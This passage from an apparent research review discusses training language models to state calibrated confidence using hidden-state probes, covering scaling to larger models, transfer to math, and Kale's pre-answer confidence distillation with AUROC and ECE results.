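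### What this implies for a stronger model's labels

Xi and colleagues reject an outside judge as a source of labels because its scores don't come from the student's own knowledge. They didn't test one, but their results are still relevant. If a stronger model graded every student answer perfectly, its labels would be at least as accurate as success rates, but they would depend on the same facts that the student lacks. For example, a stronger model that knows Obama was born in Honolulu can reject "Chicago", but a student trained on that label learns little about its other association errors. Scores for the stronger model's own answers would also usually be too high for the student on average.

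A stronger model's grades can still be useful if a probe learns to predict them from the student's hidden states and its predictions serve as the confidence labels. The smaller Qwen model was trained on labels made this way from the larger model's grades, so the labels kept only the part of the grades that the smaller model's hidden states could predict.

The probe might not need the student's own states. Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on another model's states often predict success about as well. These studies did not test whether a student could learn labels from such a probe equally well.

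How much a probe adds beyond the visible text is also uncertain. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of a generated answer match or beat hidden-state probes. Xi and colleagues instead found that their probe beat a score based on four text features, including the response's length and signs of hesitation. On TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.858 for the text-based score.

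### Larger models and other kinds of questions

The student runs without a probe, but building its training set requires access to the original model's hidden states and choosing a layer separately for each model. Xi and colleagues tested two models with at most 14 billion parameters, on short answers that a grader can check. Probes require clear grades, which are hard to get for essays or open-ended advice.

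Probes may work less well on larger models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used probes to separate facts a model knew from facts it never got right in eight attempts. AUROC was 0.953 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.923 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.890 for a 31-billion-parameter one. The comparison covers only three models from two families, so the decline may not be due to size.

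*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar method on models of up to 72 billion parameters. For models of 7 to 32 billion, the trained confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researcher read the confidence from token probabilities instead of the written number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads the accuracy signal from the hidden states and steers the model's stated confidence to match, without changing the model's weights. This method needs access to the hidden states whenever the model is used.

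Mathematics is a harder test for a probe trained on trivia. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge tests, but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe still ranked Qwen's answers to MATH-500 well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398. Qwen got 94.4% of these answers right, so most of the calibration error must come from scores that were too low.

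The student trained on that probe's labels did not show the same error. Its stated confidence on MATH-500 had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.872, compared with an AUROC of 0.718 for a student trained without the new labels. The AUROC is more informative here because low ECE is easy to reach when nearly every answer is right.

### Confidence before solving a problem

The probes that labelled these students read the hidden state after the reasoning, when the model has done most of its computation. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) used such late estimates to train a predictor that runs before the model starts reasoning. This predictor is a separate regression on the hidden states, and the language model doesn't change.

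The method first fits a probe to states from after the answer, using grades as labels. The probe gives attempt i a score tᵢ. A second predictor then reads the state from before the answer and produces an estimate ĉᵢ. Training minimizes

Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)².

Like the teachers with privileged context described earlier, this teacher has information that the predictor lacks, but it scores whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. If its scores are calibrated for each kind of question, they average to the model's success rate, so the targets aren't inflated. They are also less noisy than grades. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems that look alike before it answers. The grades are 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. If the later probe scores half of the attempts at 0.7 and half at 0.3, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is only 0.04.

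Kale tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. In the table, "early" means an ordinary probe on states from before the answer, and "late" means the probe on states from after it. The ECEs come from a smaller run with 600 training examples per domain.

| Domain | AUROC, early | AUROC, distilled | AUROC, late | ECE, early | ECE, distilled | ECE, late |
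|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

By these averages, distillation closed 58% of the AUROC gap on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, possibly from averaging each model's result separately. The late probe takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation to run, because the model has to answer first.

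The calibration is less impressive than the ranking. The datasets were balanced so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 would therefore produce an ECE of at most 0.15, which is lower than the distilled predictor's ECE on logic and mathematics.

The improvement required both the late scores and a suitable method for fitting them. On factual questions, the distilled predictor's ECE was 0.121 with ridge regression, which minimizes squared error, but 0.183 with logistic regression. Ridge regression on the grades instead of the late scores gave 0.220. Kale also reports that distillation beats an ordinary early probe with only 25 training examples. However, the late probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set of about 1,000 graded answers, so the whole method needs far more than 25 examples.

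On a new dataset from the same domain, the distilled predictor was still slightly better calibrated than the early probe. With 500 training examples, its ECE averaged 0.273 over the five models, compared with 0.306 for the early probe. It had no consistent advantage when trained on one domain and tested on another, such as factual recall and then mathematics. Its ECE was 0.621 with 400 examples and 0.561 with 500, compared with 0.582 and 0.601 for the early probe. Both were far worse than a constant confidence of 0.5, so a developer would need graded answers from every domain where the predictor will be used.
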